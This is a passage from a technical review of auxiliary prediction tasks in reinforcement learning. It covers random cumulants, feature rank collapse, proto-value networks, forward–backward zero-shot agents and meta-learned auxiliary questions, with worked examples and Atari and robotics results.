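A network with one value head and no reward can make its value estimates correct just by shrinking that head's weights. The features then receive almost no gradient and may never come to represent the environment's structure.

Many heads change this. Lyle and Rowland first analysed an ensemble, in which every head estimates the same value function from its own random initial weights. They let the number of heads grow without limit, scaled the weights down to match, and held them fixed while the features learned. Each head pulls on a feature in proportion to its error times its weight on that feature. A head's error also depends on its weights for all the other features, but these are random and uncorrelated, so their effects cancel across the heads. What remains for each feature φ is

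dφ/dt = γPφ − φ + εR

where ε is a random number that differs between features. This is the same motion as for the value estimates above, except that the reward has a random multiplier.

Without reward, the subspace spanned by the features turns towards the slowest-fading patterns, just as the two-state estimates turned towards (1, 1). These patterns are useful features, closely related to proto-value functions. But the features shrink exponentially towards zero, the same collapse that can ruin self-prediction. With reward, the formula implies a milder problem, which is that every feature ends up as a multiple of the same value function, so they span only one dimension, however many there are.

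Random cumulants prevent both. If each head estimates the value of its own random cumulant, the reward term εR becomes a separate random vector z for each feature, and the feature settles at

φ = (I − γP)⁻¹z

which is the value function of z. In the two-state example, suppose z is 1 on steps out of the first state and 0 otherwise for one feature, and the reverse for another. The features settle at (6.79, 3.21) and (3.21, 6.79). Together they can express any value function over the two states, including one for a reward that the agent hasn't yet found.

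If there is no reward, zero is the correct value for every head of an ensemble, so features of zero produce no error. Random cumulants instead give the heads different, nonzero correct values, which the network can produce only if its features stay large and distinct. On average, these features favour the same directions as in the principal-component result for one head per state. In the two-state case, a random z produces a component along (1, 1) that is typically 2.8 times as large as the one along (1, −1).

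Lyle and Rowland compared these features along a value-improvement path by running policy iteration on a chain of 30 states, with a reward of 2 at the left end and 1 at the right. They computed four features from each policy's transitions and measured how well these could represent the value functions of other policies. The directions that random cumulants favour generally transferred better than the slowest-fading patterns or random features. When each set of features also included the current value function, the slowest-fading patterns were best at representing the next one.

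### Many discounts and policies can average out

In the limit of many heads with fixed random weights, predicting value under several discounts or several policies adds surprisingly little variety to the features. If half the heads have a discount of 0.5 and half have 0.9, every feature evolves as if all the heads had a discount of 0.7. With several policies, the features evolve according to the average of the policies' transitions, so giving each head a randomly chosen deterministic policy has the same effect on this part of the motion as giving all of them the uniformly random policy.

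The averaging happens because every feature feeds every kind of head equally. Lyle and Rowland address this by initializing the heads for each discount or policy with weights in a separate subspace. For example, with ten features, the heads for one discount could use only the first five and the heads for the other only the last five. Each group of features then learns from its own task, so the network keeps the results of both.

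This result applies to an idealised network and doesn't show that such tasks fail in practice. Past policies worked well on Atari with a finite number of heads whose weights could be trained. But the result does mean that a designer can't assume more predictions will give more varied features.

### When the head weights also learn

Fixed head weights make the mathematics manageable, but most agents train heads and features together. Lyle and Rowland simulated both cases in a four-room grid with no reward, ten features and 1, 20 or 200 heads. With many heads and fixed weights, the features moved towards smooth patterns, as the theorem predicts. When the weights could learn, a feature at first resembled a smooth pattern but later converged to the least smooth one, which changes sharply between neighbouring cells. With a single head, the features hardly changed. Lyle and Rowland left explaining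 the late reversal to future work.

In their 2023 paper on bootstrapping, Le Lan and colleagues let the head weights learn but assumed that they adjust fully at every moment. Their main theorem concerns one head per state, each predicting visits to its state, so the heads can't satisfy their targets by outputting zero. It requires P to have a full set of real eigenvectors and gives every state equal weight. Under these conditions, bootstrapped training can stably settle only on the subspace spanned by the slowest-fading patterns. This subspace is invariant, meaning that averaging any function in it over the next states gives another function in it. Training on exact targets instead selects the leading left singular vectors of the successor representation, as in the four-room theory.

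In the two-state example, bootstrapping and exact targets give the same features because P is symmetric. If the agent instead stays in the second state with probability only 0.5, bootstrapping with one feature still gives (1, 1), but exact targets give a feature proportional to (1, 0.87). The first state's values vary more across cumulants, so fitting them well reduces the total squared error more than fitting the second state's.

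Bootstrapped features may never converge. If three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, two features keep rotating through the space of possible features. This is harmless for a main head that also bootstraps, because its weights can rotate to compensate and all the features along the way are equally good on average. Which kind of feature is better also depends on how the main head learns. Features trained on exact targets are best for a main head that fits complete returns. For a main head that bootstraps, Le Lan and colleagues found in a four-state room that the invariant features gave lower error as the transitions became less symmetric, though neither kind was optimal.

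They also worked out how many random cumulants a network needs when it trains on exact targets. Their bound guarantees a subspace within 0.1 of the ideal one only if there are at least 100 more cumulants than features. The bound requires the fewest cumulants when a few patterns in the environment are much stronger than the rest. When they pretrained agents on four rooms and on Mountain Car, where the agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley, cumulants that took the environment's transitions into account worked better than purely random ones.

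### The Atari tests

To test the theory's prediction that random cumulants should help most where reward is rare, Lyle and Rowland compared several versions of Double DQN on five Atari games. One had random-cumulant heads, another was an ensemble, and a third trained random mixtures of an ensemble's heads. They also included QR-DQN, whose heads estimate different quantiles of the return, such as the median. To get another game with rare reward, they modified Pong so that the agent sees a reward for winning a point but none for losing one.

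A random cumulant came from an untrained network f whose weights never changed:

c = 100 × (f(x′) − f(x))

where x and x′ are successive observations. Ignoring the factor of 100, the discounted sum of these differences equals a weighted average of f over the future minus its present value. Each head therefore estimates how much higher f will be, on average, than it is now. Unlike the game score, this signal changes on almost every step. The heads learned by the same rule as the main head, as in the cumulant-value task of Dabney and colleagues, so they were control heads, whereas the theorems describe prediction heads under one policy.

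The agent with random cumulants generally did well in the sparse-reward games, including sparse Pong. It was especially strong in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Scores also improved in the games with frequent reward, where Lyle and Rowland had expected random cumulants to reduce them, though training was unstable in Seaquest. When they varied the number of heads, the results followed different patterns for random cumulants, ensembles and random mixtures, so no single number suited all three.

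The comparison has limits. The only evidence on rare reward comes from Montezuma's Revenge and sparse Pong, because no agent learned to play Lyle and Rowland's sparse versions of Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert reasonably well. They also tuned the random-cumulant agent more than the other agents, trying several cumulant scales and limits on gradient size as well as learning rates. The unexpected gains with frequent reward come from only four games, and across all 57 games Dabney and colleagues found random cumulants the weakest of their auxiliary tasks.

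Neither the random-cumulant agents nor the ensemble agents had a second goal. The random-cumulant heads only helped the network learn. The agent never used them to choose actions and received no reward for changing the output of f. The ensemble agents chose each action using the average of all their heads, but every head estimated the main reward.

### Measuring collapse

Scores alone don't show whether random cumulants worked by preventing collapse. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured collapse directly in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They passed 5,000 game states through a network and put the features in a matrix with one row per state. They then divided the matrix by the square root of the number of states and counted the singular values above a small threshold. This count, called the feature rank, is the number of directions in which features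 differ enough for a head to use.

In the two-state example with no reward, suppose two features start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and each follows the motion for many fixed heads. With a threshold of 0.01, the feature rank is 2 at time 10, 1 at time 20 and 0 at time 50. Some other measures of rank depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so they don't detect a collapse in which all the features shrink together.

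Feature rank tended to fall during training in games with sparse reward, most sharply for QR-DQN, but did not fall consistently in games with frequent reward. Random cumulants raised the rank, and in Montezuma's Revenge a higher rank accompanied a higher score. But Lyle and colleagues report that random cumulants can slow learning in complex games with frequent reward, presumably because they interfere with the main task. This finding agrees better with the 57-game results than with the gains in the 2021 tests.

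They conclude that sufficient feature rank is necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it. On games where Rainbow plays below human level, Rainbow agents with low feature rank scored less than half the average human score, while those with high rank tended to score more. In one run on sparse Pong, the features collapsed early, and the agent solved the game only after they recovered. An agent with varied features can still fail if it explores badly or can't work out which actions led to reward.

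Keeping the features varied doesn't require value prediction. Lyle and colleagues also tested auxiliary heads whose only target is what the same heads computed before training began:

L = Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − 100gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here gᵢ is one of ten heads, θ the current parameters and θ₀ the initial ones. As a GVF, each head has a continuation of 0 and an arbitrary cumulant fixed before training. With this loss, Double DQN went from scoring nothing in Montezuma's Revenge to overtaking ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. It still explored only by occasionally taking random actions, so poor features must have been partly responsible for its earlier failure. The loss also improved Rainbow's average performance over 57 games, mostly in those where it had played below human level, but slowed its learning in others such as Asteroids.

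When the researchers gave Rainbow the outputs of a separate, untrained network as extra features, performance hardly changed. The benefit therefore came from the auxiliary loss's effect on training throughout the network, not from the initial features themselves. In the games where the loss hurt performance, widening the last hidden layer reduced or removed the harm, which suggests that the heads had been taking up capacity the main task needed.

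### Rank in recent agents

Researchers now often discuss collapse as part of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new targets. Many remedies don't involve auxiliary heads. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), for example, adjusts the weights of training samples. Auxiliary losses remain an option when reward gives little guidance. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the self-prediction loss of Voelcker and colleagues for sparse rewards and small update batches.

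In 2026, Nasir and colleagues tested how an auxiliary head affects rank. Their head describes the agent's situation in words instead of predicting value, but the learning problem is similar because each of their 60 grid tasks gives a single reward at the end of a successful episode. Two measures of rank collapsed in the ordinary actor–critic agent but not in the agent with the extra head. The agent with the head did better on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks and on 40% of the next harder group. Both agents solved the easiest group, and neither could solve the hardest.

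What the head predicted mattered too. On one medium task, an agent trained to describe only its goal and subgoal earned a mean return of about 0.1, while one trained to describe only its position and last action did well. Both heads gave the shared network an error signal on every step, so frequent gradients alone can't explain the benefit. Nasir and colleagues also note that rank rises when an agent learns to complete its task, so higher rank may be a result of better performance rather than its cause.

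A high rank can accompany a worse policy. *PRIME* (2026) trains teams of drones to provide emergency communications and periodically resets units that have stopped contributing. In one comparison, PRIME had the better policy but an effective rank of about 7, while the standard method's was about 9 to 10. About 40 to 45% of the standard network's units were dormant, compared with 10 to 18% of PRIME's. The paper attributes the standard network's higher rank to noise from dormant units. Independent directions that carry only noise still add to the rank, so a head can raise it without making the features more useful.

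## Proto-value networks: features learned from auxiliary predictions alone

In the Atari experiments described so far, reward and auxiliary losses trained the shared network together, so it is hard to say how good the features would have been without reward. Farebrother and colleagues instead trained a network on auxiliary predictions alone and froze it. An agent then learned to play from reward by adjusting only a single layer of weights on top of the frozen features.

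### From single states to sets of states

Their method, proto-value networks, extends the successor representation. An Atari screen hardly ever repeats exactly, so a head that counted visits to a single screen would have a cumulant of zero on almost every step. The successor measure replaces single states with sets of states:

ψ(x, a, S) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Xₜ ∈ S | X₀ = x, A₀ = a)

Here t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the target policy chooses every action after a. The result is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in the set S. In the earlier example of three states in a line with a discount of 0.5, the expected discounted visits from the first state are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the measure for the set containing the second and third states is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

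In theory, predicting visits to sets of states instead of single states loses little. Farebrother and colleagues proved that the best features for an idealised network span the leading singular vectors of the successor measure. If the transitions are symmetric, predicting visits to every possible set of k states gives the same principal components as predicting visits to single states, for any k smaller than the number of states. Only the constant pattern gains weight relative to the others. With four states and all six pairs as the sets, its relative weight triples.

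### Building and training the heads

A game has far too many sets of screens to list, so the researchers used untrained neural networks to define them. Each auxiliary task has its own random network g, whose weights never change, and an adjustable offset b. A screen x belongs to the task's set if g(x) + b is at least 0. The cumulant is 1 for screens in the set and 0 for all others.

Without tuning, such a network might mark nearly every screen or none. Farebrother and colleagues adjust b by quantile regression until the network marks a chosen fraction of screens. To mark 1%, for example, each marked screen lowers b by 99 small units and each unmarked screen raises it by one, so the changes balance when one screen in a hundred is marked. They chose the fraction to be close to how often Atari games give reward.

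The heads learn from recorded play. For a recorded step from x to x′, the target for head i is

cᵢ(x) + γ × (average over actions a′ of ψᵢ(x′, a′))

Averaging over the next actions makes the uniformly random policy the target policy. Suppose x is unmarked, γ is 0.9, and the head's estimates for three next actions are 0, 3 and 6. The target is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A control head would use the largest estimate and get 5.4. The method needs no weighting to correct for the difference between the recorded policy and the random one, because the head estimates a value for every next action, including those the recorded player did not take.

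After pretraining, the researchers discard the auxiliary heads and freeze the rest of the network. The agent then plays for reward and learns a separate set of weights for each action. It computes an action's value as a sum of the frozen features, using those weights.

### Results on 46 games

The main test used 100 auxiliary tasks and a network eight times its normal width. On each of 46 Atari games, the agent had 3.75 million steps to learn from reward. DQN, an agent from 2015 that learns its features and action values together from reward, is normally trained for 50 million steps.

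Proto-value networks had better aggregate scores than four alternatives with the same frozen-feature procedure: an untrained network, random cumulants, a self-predictive network and a network trained to imitate the recorded actions. The scores for individual games vary much more:

| Game | DQN, 50M steps | Frozen features pretrained on reward | Proto-value network | Random cumulants | Untrained network |
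|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,953 | 13,096 | 15,401 | 348 | 523 |
| Demon Attack | 4,428 | 101,851 | 78,671 | 2,408 | 123 |
| Breakout | 96 | 297 | 16 | 334 | 6.5 |
| Crazy Climber | 100,159 | 137,240 | 19,259 | 133,041 | 10,179 |
| Space Invaders | 1,466 | 28,808 | 871 | 988 | 131 |

The proto-value network scored higher than random cumulants in 34 of the 46 games and higher than DQN in 13. Matching DQN even in a minority of games is impressive for an agent that can only reweight fixed features. However, the comparison of 3.75 million steps with 50 million excludes the recorded play used in pretraining and covers only play with reward. The recordings also came from agents that were learning to score, so reward influenced which screens appeared in them, even though the auxiliary heads never received it.

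The column for features pretrained on reward gives the best estimate of what the auxiliary predictions missed. Those features went through the same freezing and 3.75 million steps, and did better in 39 of the 46 games. The per-game scores come from one pretraining run for each method, so small differences mean little, but a margin of 39 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. Auxiliary predictions alone can produce features good enough to play many games, but pretraining on reward usually produces better ones.

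Farebrother and colleagues also tried defining the sets with hash functions, which assign each distinct image an effectively arbitrary label, so changing one pixel can move a screen out of the set. These cumulants did much worse than those from random networks, although still better than no pretraining. A random convolutional network tends to give similar images similar outputs, so its sets group screens that look alike. The hash-based heads had just as many targets and equally frequent errors to learn from, but similar screens no longer had similar cumulants.

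### Network size and the number of heads

To see how many tasks a network can use, the researchers pretrained networks of one, two, four and eight times the normal width with between 0 and 100 tasks. They used five games and scored each agent after one million steps with reward. At every width, some auxiliary tasks were markedly better than none. But the double-width network did best with only 10 tasks, and the eight-times-width network with 50 to 100. Widening the network helped even when there were few tasks.

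A common explanation for why auxiliary heads can hurt performance is that their gradients interfere with the main task's. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, suggest this for an agent that played three scenarios in the 3D game VizDoom while predicting the discounted future of every pixel under its own policy. When the agent learned from sequences of 8 steps instead of 128, it failed without the predictions but learned with them if the loss weights were well chosen. Too large a weight reduced its score, and the best weight differed between scenarios. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal had expected longer prediction horizons to help more, but found no clear pattern across discounts of 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

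The results for proto-value networks may come from competition among the auxiliary tasks. Each random network defines an arbitrary function of the screen, and a small proto-value network may have to fit all of these functions roughly instead of a few well. That fits the finding that wider networks can use more tasks. Interference with the main task can't explain the results, because pretraining has no main loss. The total strength of the training signal can't explain them either, because the loss is averaged over heads, so a hundred heads don't simply affect the features ten times as strongly as ten.

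It doesn't explain why the useful numbers of tasks are so small. The eightfold network has tens of millions of parameters, and according to the theory for unlimited networks, many more tasks should be better. The guarantee of Le Lan and colleagues for random cumulants required at least 100 more cumulants than features. Part of the answer may be that each task has an output for every action, so ten tasks in a game with 18 actions provide 180 targets, though these are strongly related. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that individual tasks produce richer features than expected, but they say it is unclear why adding tasks makes the features worse. Pretraining may also have stopped too soon. Going from 10 tasks to 100 cuts each task's share of the loss to a tenth, so each might need more updates to have the same effect.

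### Random and greedy target policies

Farebrother and colleagues also tried replacing the average in the target with a maximum. This turned each prediction head into a control head, which learned the value of the best policy for reaching its set. The recordings and cumulants stayed the same, but the median score fell sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to overestimation and gaps in the data.

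Overestimation arises because taking the maximum favors estimates with positive errors. Suppose four actions are each worth 1 and the current estimates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is correct, but the maximum is 0.2 too high. If this happens in every state and γ is 0.99, bootstrapping passes the error back until all the estimates are 0.99 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 19.8 too high. An agent that acts on such estimates can discover that they are wrong by trying the overrated actions, but a head trained on fixed recordings can't be corrected this way.

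Rafiee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about target policies. They compared four:

- uniformly random actions
- "sticky" actions, which repeat the previous action with probability 0.9 and otherwise choose at random
- the main task's own policy
- greedy policies, each maximising one cumulant

The researchers pretrained features for Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging a two-link arm above a bar) and two grid worlds, one empty and one with a locked door and a key. The cumulants were either the observations or their changes from step to step. They then froze the features and trained a new network on them to perform the main task.

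Pretraining on almost every set of auxiliary tasks was better than no pretraining. When the cumulants were changes in observation, greedy policies helped most in almost every environment. When the cumulants were the observations themselves, sticky and greedy policies did best in Mountain Car, the random policy did best in the door-and-key environment, and the choice of policy made little difference in the other two. The main task's policy was often among the least useful, and in Acrobot it was worse than no pretraining when the cumulants were changes in observation.

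Farebrother and colleagues changed the target policy but kept the data fixed. Rafiee and colleagues changed both, because during pretraining their agent followed the policy it was learning about. For the greedy tasks, it alternated among the greedy policies, 12 in Mountain Car and 36 in the grid worlds. Its auxiliary cumulants were therefore goals that guided its actions during pretraining, but not during the main task.

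Differences in how much of the environment the training data covers could explain many of these results. In Mountain Car, random pushes largely cancel out and leave the car near the bottom of the valley, while sticky pushes carry it up the slopes. In a grid world, repeating an action often means spinning on the spot or walking into a wall, and the sticky policy did worse there with change cumulants. A policy that maximises change has to keep finding new views, whereas one that maximises the observation itself can stop wherever the pixels are brightest, which may be why random behaviour did better with the door and key. Coverage doesn't readily explain why a competent main-task policy gave good results in the grid worlds with change cumulants, since such a policy covers little besides the route to the goal. This account is only an inference, because Rafiee and colleagues did not measure which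 states each policy visited.

Coverage also affects whether a control head's targets are accurate. Greedy heads trained on recordings can't correct their overestimates as they could if they collected their own data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related pattern in a simulated maze, where an agent's predicted values rose as its dataset became smaller and less varied. This difference in data collection would explain why greedy targets helped in the experiments of Rafiee and colleagues but hurt in those of Farebrother and colleagues.

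This account fits both studies, but neither tests it directly. A direct test would train random and greedy heads on the same datasets, some with broad coverage and some with narrow coverage, and compare the frozen features. Coverage also doesn't explain why a random policy's values are useful to an agent that shouldn't act randomly. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) offers a partial answer for language models solving mathematics problems. In this case, the random policy's value for a step is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later step is random. The paper proves that always taking the step with the highest value is optimal in its setting. A step with a value above zero can still lead to a correct answer, so if any correct answer is reachable, taking the highest-valued step keeps at least one reachable.

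The argument holds only if every answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose one door leads to a sure reward of 6, and another leads to a choice between 10 and 0. Under a random policy, the doors are worth 6 and 5, so an agent that acts on these values picks the first door, although the second is worth 10 to an agent that chooses well. Both values could still help a new head learn the right answer if it uses them as features.

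### Giving the agent a reward after training

Proto-value networks discard their heads and learn new weights for each game's reward. But a successor measure is enough to evaluate a policy on any reward, because the policy's value is the sum over states of its expected visits times the reward there. Several recent agents therefore keep their heads. They train without a task reward, then receive one and act on it without changing any parameters. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot learning this way and excludes fine-tuning and planning, so proto-value networks would not qualify.

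The best-known design is the forward–backward method, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021. It approximates the successor measure by a product,

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how often state s′ occurs in the data and z is a list of numbers that identifies a policy. Given a reward r, the agent sets z to the average of B(s)r(s) over sampled states and takes the action with the highest F · z.

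Suppose B gives two numbers per state. One of four sampled states has B = (1, 0.5) and a reward of 4, and the other three have no reward. Then z = (1, 0.5). If F is (0.2, 0.9) for turning left and (0.8, 0.1) for turning right, the estimated values are 0.65 and 0.85, so the agent turns right. If the reward moves to a state with B = (0, 1), then z = (0, 1). With the same F, the values become 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent turns left.

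The predictions now choose the actions instead of only helping to train the network. The cumulants are the learned features, and z determines how strongly the agent pursues or avoids each one. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common variant that finds z by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the features. If the fit is exact and training has succeeded, the resulting policy is optimal. If the fit is inexact, the agent pursues the closest reward that its features can represent. For example, if the features only distinguish the two halves of a building, an agent rewarded for reaching one desk will go to the correct half but have no reason to approach the desk.

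*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this limitation is unavoidable. An exact representation needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated optimal values. The paper also identifies a circular dependency in training. F predicts where the policy will go, and the policy uses F to choose actions, so each keeps changing the other's target.

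The proposed remedy is to predict visits under one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. F then no longer depends on z, and the agent improves on that policy once by choosing the action with the highest value. In small test problems, the errors were about 100,000 times smaller than with the original method. Across ten simulated control domains, zero-shot performance was 24% better on average. With only one round of improvement, the agent may remain far from the best policy even if its predictions are perfect.

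This result favours fixed target policies, as the Atari test did, but Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) found the reverse on average in *TD-JEPA*. Their agent predicts the discounted future features of the policies it is training, each of which maximises a different combination of features. On 65 tasks from 13 datasets, they compared it with agents that predict features under the policy that collected the data. Scores are returns out of 1,000 on the control tasks and percentages of successful attempts on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks.

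| What the agent predicts | Control, from images | Control, from body sensors | OGBench, from images | OGBench, from body sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, data-collecting policy | 514 | 619 | 40.3 | 26.4 |
| Long run, data-collecting policy | 582 | 645 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
| Long run, policies in training (TD-JEPA) | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

Predicting further ahead helped in every column, and predicting for the maximising policies helped further in all but one. Every method used the same data, so differences in coverage can't explain the gap. The largest gain from changing the target policy came on OGBench's sensor data, where coverage is low, but there the researchers also penalised policies for departing from the recorded actions, which may have kept the maximisation away from actions with no data. TD-JEPA also learns separate features for states and for rewards, which gives it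 an advantage unrelated to the target policy.

The scores here measure ready-made policies, while Farebrother and colleagues measured how well a new linear layer could learn from frozen features. Bagatella and colleagues also tested frozen features by training agents further on a reward. The features were often good enough for fast learning, but this test did not compare target policies.

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed policy but predicts only what the current action changes. It subtracts the policy's average future visits from the visits that follow a particular action, and keeps the strongest patterns in the difference. It computes the action's immediate effect on reward exactly, so the features only have to represent delayed effects. On reward tasks set aside for testing, the method recovered 87% of the possible improvement over the data-collecting policy in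 a small grid world, compared with 47% for the next best method. Results on the other tasks were mixed. In four rooms it recovered 51%, compared with 90% for TD-JEPA, 77% for the forward–backward method and 18% for the fixed-policy version of Zheng and colleagues. Over four running and walking tasks for a simulated cheetah, the fixed-policy version averaged 378 and the original forward–backward method 271.

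These rankings depend heavily on who runs the comparison. On a simulated walker, Tang and colleagues report an average return of 316 for TD-JEPA and 400 for the forward–backward method. Bagatella and colleagues report 785 and 812 for the same two methods, after tuning every method over similar ranges of settings and adding a separate network to process the observations. Scores differ much more between the two papers than between most methods within either paper, so the evidence does not yet establish which target policy is best.

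### Robots, and the limits of reward-free training

The approach now works on real robots. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a forward–backward agent in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. One network could imitate a recorded movement, reach a pose or maximise a new reward without retraining. Given the sum of a reward for moving backwards and a reward for raising the arms, the robot did both. *BFM-Zero* built on *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), in which an agent controlling a simulated humanoid was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks. *P-BFM* (2026) extends the method to robots that perceive the terrain, and *I-BFM* (2026) extends it to carrying, pushing and kicking objects.

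BFM-Zero's policy was also trained with a reward for resembling human motion recordings and penalties for unsafe movements, so it did not learn from predictions alone. It was weakest at maximising new rewards. Compared with an idealised version that had full information and unvarying physics, the deployable agent was 26% worse at this but 2% worse at tracking movements. Li and colleagues think this is partly because the agent infers z from a small random sample of states, which occasionally gives a very poor policy.

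*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies two broader problems. These agents need data that covers most states and actions, but they struggle to collect it themselves because their policies settle into a narrow range of behaviour. They also fail when trained across several environments with different dynamics, because the same action then leads to different futures and the predictions average over them. A humanoid agent trained under varying wind and gravity had a tracking error of 133, compared with 117 for one trained under normal conditions. Giving the first agent a learned estimate of the current dynamics reduced its error to 122.

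The final agent, MetaBFM, brings reward back into training by learning from a set of rewarded tasks alongside reward-free prediction. An extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states helps it collect varied data. It could match an agent trained only on the rewarded tasks when tested on similar ones, and handle reward functions outside that set.

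## Agents that learn which predictions to make

In most of the agents described so far, people chose the cumulants or drew them at random, and could judge the choice only by the final scores. An agent can instead learn its cumulants by adjusting or replacing them according to how much they help with the main task. Methods measure that help differently, so one method might keep a prediction that another would discard.

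### A network that sets the questions

In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019), Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues train two networks. The first has a policy head, a value head and normally 128 prediction heads on top of shared layers. The second, the question network, outputs a cumulant and a discount for each prediction head. Its input is the next few observations, so the agent must wait a few steps to compute a training target. This doesn't delay its actions, because the agent chooses them without using the question network or the prediction heads. The target policy for every prediction head is the agent's current policy.

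Let θ be the parameters of the first network and η those of the question network. In one round of training, the agent plays, updates θ, plays again with the new θ, and so on for L updates (normally ten), while η stays the same:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − α∇[L_main(θₖ₋₁) + L_ans(θₖ₋₁, η)]

Here L_ans is the error of the prediction heads on the current questions. The agent then adds up the main-task losses after these updates and changes η to reduce the sum:

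η ← η − β ∂/∂η [L_main(θ₁) + … + L_main(θ_L)]

η affects the main loss only indirectly. It sets the targets of the prediction heads, training towards those targets changes the features, and the features affect the main loss. Tracing these effects back through all L updates gives the derivative of the main loss with respect to η, which is called a meta-gradient. The next round starts from θ_L and the new η.

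Suppose the shared network computes one feature x for a state, and the main value head and a prediction head both output x. The true main value is 4. The prediction head has a continuation of 0 and a cumulant of η, so its target is η. Only the prediction head trains x, and each update moves x halfway to η. If x starts at 0 and η at 1, two updates take x to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The main loss, half the squared error, is 6.13 after the first update and 5.28 after the second. A small increase in η would have raised x by 0.5 times that increase after one update and 0.75 times after two. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.5 × (0.5 − 4) + 0.75 × (0.75 − 4) = −4.19, and a step size of β = 0.1 changes the cumulant from 1 to 1.42.

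In this example, the cumulant moves towards the main value, but the best cumulant is not exactly 4. If x always starts at 0, the summed loss is smallest with η = 6.15 over two updates and η = 4.32 over ten, because a target above 4 brings x close to 4 sooner. In this method, calling a question useful therefore means only that training on its answer lowers the main-task loss over the next few updates.

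### Training the features only through the answers

In their strictest experiments, Veeriah and colleagues blocked the main task's gradient from the shared network, so only the prediction heads' errors trained the features. The policy and value heads still learned from reward. The tests included Puddleworld, a navigation task in a continuous space, and a four-room grid where the agent had to collect two objects in the right order. Agents with discovered questions learned optimal policies in both. Agents that predicted the next reward, or answered questions from a fixed random question network, learned notably worse policies.

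On Atari, agents with discovered questions learned policies comparable to those of IMPALA, an actor–critic agent that trained its features on the main task for 200 million frames. Their policies were significantly better than IMPALA's in Gravitar and Frostbite, two of the six games reported. Agents with the comparison tasks, which now included pixel control, learned almost nothing. Each result averages only three runs, and the agents with discovered questions needed more experience than agents that trained their features directly on the main task.

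Reward still influenced the features in these experiments, because the main-task loss trained the question network, which set the targets that trained the features. Random questions and pixel control have no such connection to reward, and the reward-prediction head looked only one step ahead. The experiments therefore show that learned cumulants can carry enough information about the main task to train good features. Proto-value networks support a different claim, because their cumulants never depended on reward. Veeriah and colleagues' method allows a cumulant to become a close copy of the reward, as in the example above, and they did not analyse what the discovered cumulants measured.

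Random questions may also have failed because they were all simple ones about discounted sums under the current policy. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* made many of its random questions depend on particular actions. One such question might be how much the output of an untrained network will change over the next two steps if the agent takes a given action twice. An agent whose features were trained only on these predictions, with the main task's gradient blocked, played better than an ordinary actor–critic. When the main task trained the features too, the random predictions were competitive with pixel control. This suggests that a richer form of question can partly make up for a lack of selection, but the two papers used different baseline agents, so it doesn't show that such questions are as good as discovered ones.

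The method was sensitive to its settings. In the object-collecting grid, two questions were too few to learn an optimal policy, while 128 slowed learning. When the meta-gradient covered only one or two updates, the agent never learned anything meaningful, probably because a new question changes the features first and the main heads need several more updates to use them. Covering 25 updates worked better than covering 50, perhaps because gradients through more updates are noisier.

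Designers usually let the main task and the auxiliary heads train the features together. Veeriah and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games. In the ten games where pixel control helped most, discovered questions produced large gains over IMPALA in six, small gains in two and losses in two. They also led to higher median scores than pixel control in these games, even though the selection favoured pixel control. No auxiliary task improved on IMPALA in every game. The comparison did not include random questions.

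Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) applied the same design to a stock-trading agent in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*. They argue that a hand-designed task, such as predicting volatility, may stop being suitable when market conditions change. They report higher returns than the baselines on four stock indices.

### Proposing, scoring and replacing questions

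Computing a meta-gradient requires storing a copy of the parameters for every update in the round. In *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022) tried a less demanding method that generates questions at random, scores them and regularly replaces the worst.

Each question is about reaching a subgoal, such as a particular cell of a grid. The cumulant is −1 on every step, the continuation is 0 at the subgoal and 1 elsewhere, and the target policy maximises the expected sum of cumulants. The correct value is therefore minus the expected number of steps to the subgoal by the best route. These are control heads, but the agent never uses their policies to choose actions.

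To score a question, the agent has to know which features it produced. Normally every head's gradient reaches every feature, so no feature belongs to one question. Rafiee and colleagues instead divide the features among the tasks. Every head can use all the features, but only one task's gradient trains each of them. The score of feature k is

uₖ = f̄ₖ × Σₐ |wₖₐ|

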